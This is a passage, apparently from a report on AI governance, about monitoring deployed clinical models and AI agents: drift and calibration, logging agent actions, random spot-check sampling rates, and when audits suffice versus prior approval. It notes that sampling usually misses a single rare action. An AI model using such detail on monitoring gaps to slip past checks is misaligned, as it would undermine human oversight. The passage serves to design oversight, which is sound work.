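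Published evidence on how well monitoring works is limited. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* covers 39 sources, of which a third were opinion pieces or narrative reviews, another third were simulations, and one was a guideline. El Arab and colleagues found few direct studies of live systems. Most of these were in rich countries, and many were in radiology.

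The problems those studies detected were often local and hidden by averages. In one, false alarms varied with the make of the scanner. In another, the model's probabilities lost their calibration, but AUROC couldn't show this because the model still ranked patients about as well as before. One model did much worse in its first silent trial on new patients than it had on stored data, so the hospital found the problem before anyone relied on the output.

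Some apparent drift may be noise. A diagnostic model for COVID-19 averaged an AUROC of about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use and ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 across the four quarters of that period, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. With 100 infected and 100 uninfected patients in each quarter, chance alone could produce swings of that size. A hospital that retrained the model after the worst quarter might have been responding only to random variation.

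### Agents, and spot checks in place of review

Agents are harder to monitor because their work spreads over many systems. Rao and colleagues describe identifiers for agents as immature and not yet standardised, so a bank or a register may be unable to tell whether a request came from an agent, or from which one. When staff use AI tools through personal accounts, the employer's logs don't record that use. The grants agency can at least give each agent its own credentials and compare the agent's log every night with the records of what the payment and letter systems did. Any action that appears in only one of the two needs an explanation.

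People can't read everything an agent does, so they have to sample. If an agent takes 300 actions a day and staff check a random 5%, a fault that affects ten actions has a 40% chance of showing up in the sample, and one that affects 60 has a 95% chance. The sample will usually miss a single disastrous action, so irreversible actions need approval beforehand.

Some scholars would extend sampling to much of what clinicians now review case by case. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that case-by-case review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that patients can't rely on it as a failsafe. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises an article by the law professor W. Nicholson Price II, who similarly thinks most clinicians lack the time or expertise to judge each recommendation. In the long run, he would have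 regulators test systems for use with minimal oversight and experts spot-check random samples afterwards. This could also bring medical AI to places with few specialists.

The case for auditing only a sample is strong for the agency's automatic approvals, since reviewing them all would cost far more than the wrong payments it could prevent. Auditing 200 a month costs 20,000 euros and shows whether the error rate is rising. The case is weak for refusals, because estimating how often the system is wrong protects later applicants, but a wrongly refused household whose file was not in the sample stays refused. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* makes a similar distinction, with audits afterwards for administrative tasks and stronger checks beforehand for diagnoses and treatments.

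Price's argument still applies to the agency's reviewers. If tests with planted errors show that reviewers catch few errors in some kind of referral, having them read every file of that kind protects hardly anyone. The agency could then approve those applications automatically, audit a sample, and have reviewers spend the time saved on refusals.
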